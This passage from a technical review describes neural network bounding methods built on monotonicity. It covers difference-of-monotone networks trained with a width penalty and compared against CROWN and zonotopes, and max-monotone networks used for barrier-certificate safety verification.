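The methods so far take a network's function as given and look for a good way to bound it. Another option is to choose an architecture that comes with its own bound. Fingerhut and colleagues train two networks that can only increase and subtract one from the other:

$$\Phi(x) = \Phi_+(x) - \Phi_-(x).$$

Over an input box, the output then lies between $\Phi_+(\underline{x}) - \Phi_-(\overline{x})$ and $\Phi_+(\overline{x}) - \Phi_-(\underline{x})$. Computing both bounds takes two forward passes, one at each corner, regardless of depth or the number of inputs, and requires no derivative bounds or error terms.

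### Keeping each part increasing

Each layer of both subnetworks computes $|W|h + b$, using the absolute values of its weights, so raising an input never lowers a pre-activation. If the activation function is also non-decreasing, then every layer is non-decreasing in its inputs, and so is the whole subnetwork.

This rules out SiLU as an activation inside the subnetworks, because the endpoint rule fails even for a single SiLU neuron. The output can decrease only through the subtraction, wherever $\Phi_-$ rises faster than $\Phi_+$, as in the earlier split of SiLU at its minimum.

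Using only ReLU would be sound but too restrictive, because a network with non-negative weights and ReLU can represent only convex functions. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that this is because composing increasing convex functions always gives another convex function. A 2023 design by Runje and Shankaranarayana adds a bounded activation and ReLU's point reflection, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = \min(0, x)$, which is concave. Fingerhut and colleagues follow this design, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer divided equally between ReLU, its reflection and tanh. The tanh neurons may be unnecessary, since Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers that alternate between ReLU and its reflection can match any increasing function at any finite set of points.

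### Two splits of one function

Many pairs of monotone subnetworks have the same difference, but the bounds can depend on which pair is used. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$ on $[0, 2]$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

| $\Phi_+(x)$ | $\Phi_-(x)$ | Bounds on $f$ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2\max(x-1, 0)$ | $[-2, 2]$ | 4 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | $\max(x-1, 0)$ | $[-1, 1]$ | 2 |

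The first split is the second with $\max(x-1, 0)$ added to both parts. The added term cancels in the difference, but it widens the bounds by twice its increase over the interval, here $2 \cdot 1 = 2$.

The second split gives the narrowest bound possible from a difference of increasing functions, because the bound's width equals the function's total variation and no such bound can be narrower. It is still twice as wide as the true range, $[0, 1]$.

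The example also shows why the reflected ReLU matters for tightness. The second split uses $\min(x, 1)$, which is concave, so ReLU neurons alone cannot produce it. Two convex increasing parts can represent $f$, but only with a width of at least 4. $\Phi_+$ must have a slope of at least 1 on $[0, 1]$, and therefore, by convexity, on $[1, 2]$ as well. Since $f$ has slope $-1$ on $[1, 2]$, $\Phi_-$ must have a slope of at least 2 there. Each part therefore grows by at least 2 on $[0, 2]$.

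### Training for narrow bounds

An ordinary training loss measures only the error of the difference, so it does nothing to remove a shared part that cancels. Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the bounds to the loss. For a training input $x_j$ with target $t_j$, it is

$$\|\Phi(x_j) - t_j\|^2 + \beta \cdot \big(\text{total width of the bounds on } [x_j - \epsilon,\ x_j + \epsilon]\big),$$

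where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the box and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The width comes from two forward passes, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. In the experiments, $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and $\beta$ increases in three stages so that the network fits the data before the penalty takes full effect.

Contributions from non-negative weights cannot cancel, so signals grow quickly from layer to layer unless the initial weights are small. Fingerhut and colleagues start with an average weight of 1.4 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. With 5 in place of 1.4, the network failed to learn their test function. They also tried setting negative weights to zero every 30 training epochs instead of using absolute values. After 120 epochs, 32.3% of the weights were zero and the accuracy score $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, had dropped from 0.98 to 0.76.

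A moderate penalty works well. The next table gives results for three-layer networks on two tasks, learning the function $\sin x + 0.3\sin 3x + 0.05x$ on $[-3, 3]$ and predicting the water levels in two connected tanks. The tightness ratio is the width of the bounds divided by the width of the range found by sampling, so a ratio of 1 means the bounds are exact.

| $\beta$ | Function: $R^2$ | Function: ratio | Tanks: $R^2$ | Tanks: ratio |
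|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.821 | 1.000 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the excess width without noticeably lowering accuracy. Once the split is as tight as possible, a larger penalty can reduce the width only by making the function vary less, which lowers accuracy.

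### Accuracy compared with an ordinary network

In the accuracy tests, which used no penalty, the difference network's average $R^2$ was at most 0.011 below that of an unconstrained network of similar size. Fingerhut and colleagues conclude that the constraints do not prevent effective training. But when both scores are close to 1, a small difference between them can mean a large ratio between the errors. With four layers on the sine function, the unconstrained network scored 0.9998 and the difference network 0.9895, so the difference network's squared error was roughly 50 times as large. With eight layers on the tanks, the two networks were practically equal.

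### Tightness and speed against CROWN

Fingerhut and colleagues compared the bounding methods on the same difference networks, trained on the sine function. Each input box had width 0.1. The last column gives CROWN's running time as a multiple of the time for the two forward passes.

| Layers | Difference bound | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN | CROWN's relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 | 23.5 |
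| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 | 112 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 | 193 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 | 256 |

At eight layers, the difference bound has a ratio of 1.053 and takes 0.21 milliseconds, while CROWN has a ratio of 1.264 and takes 54 milliseconds. α-CROWN is tighter than both, at 1.002, but takes 4.3 seconds. But at two layers, the difference bound is more than three times as wide as the zonotope or CROWN bounds.

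The bounds on each subnetwork are exact at any depth, so all the looseness comes from the subtraction at the end. Zonotopes and CROWN lose some tightness at every nonlinear layer. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) noted that choosing the tightest approximation for each neuron gives the tightest result for the whole network if the network is monotone, but not in general.

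The networks in this comparison were trained with $\beta = 0$, so the loss did not penalise a large shared part. The results therefore vary between training runs. In a separate experiment, also without the penalty, the average ratio at two layers was 5.92 instead of 3.58. A small penalty reduced the ratio from 1.821 to 1.024 at three layers, so it might remove much of the disadvantage of shallow networks, but Fingerhut and colleagues did not compare penalised networks with CROWN.

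The small input boxes also help. The sine function has six turning points on $[-3, 3]$, so only about one box in ten contains any. On the other boxes the function is monotone, and a perfect split would give its exact range. Over the whole of $[-3, 3]$, its total variation is about 4.05 and its range is about 2.07 wide, so even a perfect split would give bounds almost twice as wide as the range.

Interval bound propagation gives the same bounds on these networks. With no negative weights, it evaluates each linear layer once at the lower limits and once at the upper limits, and the activations preserve the order. The tightness therefore comes from the trained network, not from a better bounding method. In auto_LiRPA, interval propagation took 8 to 11 times as long as the two forward passes, but the measurements do not separate out software overhead.

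### More inputs and repeated steps

Another test used up to 100 inputs, of which only two entered the target function nonlinearly. The penalty was applied with $\beta = 0.05$, and each input could change by 0.5 in either direction. The difference bound's ratio rose from 1.045 with two inputs to 1.167 with 100. Zonotopes on an unconstrained network gave 1.65 with two inputs, 1.77 with 20 and 360 with 100. The figure of 360 is a poor comparison, because at least one of the unconstrained networks with 100 inputs had an $R^2$ below 0.9. Fingerhut and colleagues say they do not use such cases to compare methods, but they include this one in their main results.

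The ratio of 1.045 is also too low for the target function. By a rough calculation, even a perfect split of the two-input target would give about 1.10 on boxes of this size, so the trained networks must have smoothed out some of the target's rises and falls. Their $R^2$ was at least 0.9, but it could have been that high even if they had missed most of the smaller of the two nonlinear terms.

When a network predicts the next state of a system, its output bounds can serve as the input box for the next step. On the tanks, the bounds from the difference networks stayed close to the sampled states for up to 40 steps. Zonotopes propagated through an unconstrained eight-layer network exceeded a median size of $10^6$ after 11 steps. The tanks suit the difference form especially well because, with constant inflow, a higher starting level never leads to a lower level later. In principle, $\Phi_+$ could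 learn this behaviour alone, with $\Phi_-$ constant, which would make the bounds exact for the network.

All of these tasks are small regression problems, and none involves image classification. The guarantee covers only the network, not the physical system it models.

The method cannot bound an already trained SiLU network. Meyer's algorithm works on the trained weights, whereas a difference network must be trained on the same task to replace the original. If it is trained to imitate the SiLU network, its bounds apply only to the imitation, and extending them to the original would require a guaranteed limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

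### Max-monotone networks

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train a monotone network to prove that another system never reaches an unsafe state. That system must also be monotone, meaning that a higher state or input never leads to a lower next state, but its equations can be unknown as long as a simulator is available. The unsafe set must be upper-closed, meaning that raising any entry of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as when traffic counts as congested above a certain density.

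The network computes a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, and that cannot cross from low to high as the system moves. Alavi and colleagues prove that under these conditions the system is safe exactly when an increasing certificate exists. They then divide the state space into boxes and check only corners. In the simplest version, with thresholds $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$ and a transition function $f$, the conditions are:

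- $B(\overline{x}) \le \gamma$ for every box that covers initial states,
- $B(\underline{x}) \ge \eta$ for every box that covers unsafe states, and
- if $B(\underline{x}) \le \delta$, then $B(f(\overline{x})) \le \delta$, for every box.

The third condition covers every state in the box because both $B$ and $f$ are increasing. If some state $x$ in the box has $B(x) \le \delta$, the lower corner does too, and the next state from $x$ is no higher than the next state from the upper corner. The same argument covers disturbances, using the corners of their own boxes. The training loss adds up the violations of these conditions, so a loss of exactly zero proves that they all hold.

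A more general version looks $K$ steps ahead and can work with far fewer boxes. On a model of two road segments, four boxes were enough with $K = 100$, but the one-step version needed 103,000.

The architecture, called a max-monotone network, has several branches. One branch takes the largest entry of the state, $\max_i x_i$. Each of the others computes several weighted sums with non-negative weights and takes the largest. Every branch passes its result through a small increasing network, and the output is the smallest of the values these networks produce. Maxima and minima preserve order, so the whole network is increasing. Taking the minimum also lets it represent non-convex functions. It can approximate any continuous increasing function with bounded partial derivatives on the unit cube.

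Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic model with 1,000 road segments in 542 seconds and a power-grid model with 13,659 states in 787 seconds. Two earlier methods, which do not exploit monotonicity, failed on a population model with only three states. Neither an ordinary network with non-negative weights nor an older min-max design could certify the traffic model or a population model with 2,000 states within 12 hours. The benchmarks favour the new architecture because its first branch computes the largest entry of the state, which alone determines whether a state is initial or unsafe. Ordinary monotone networks may do better on other problems, and *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses them for a related kind of certificate.

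The large state counts are also less impressive because monotonicity makes the underlying problems easy. In the traffic model, the trajectory that starts at the highest initial state and always receives the largest inflow stays above every other trajectory. If it avoids the unsafe set, so do all the others, so a single simulation can check safety over any finite time. The certificate extends the guarantee to all later times. In the power-grid example, the task is to find a safe controller. A lower control input never leads to a higher state, so always applying the lowest input is at least as safe as any other choice.

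Fingerhut and colleagues can model functions that both rise and fall because they subtract one monotone network from another, but the subtraction also loosens the bounds. Alavi and colleagues don't use subtraction, so the corner values of their network are exact, and their guarantee covers the simulated system itself. However, that system has to be monotone. They note that the doubled system described earlier can turn any system into a monotone one, but building it requires a decomposition function, which a simulator that only returns the next state does not provide.
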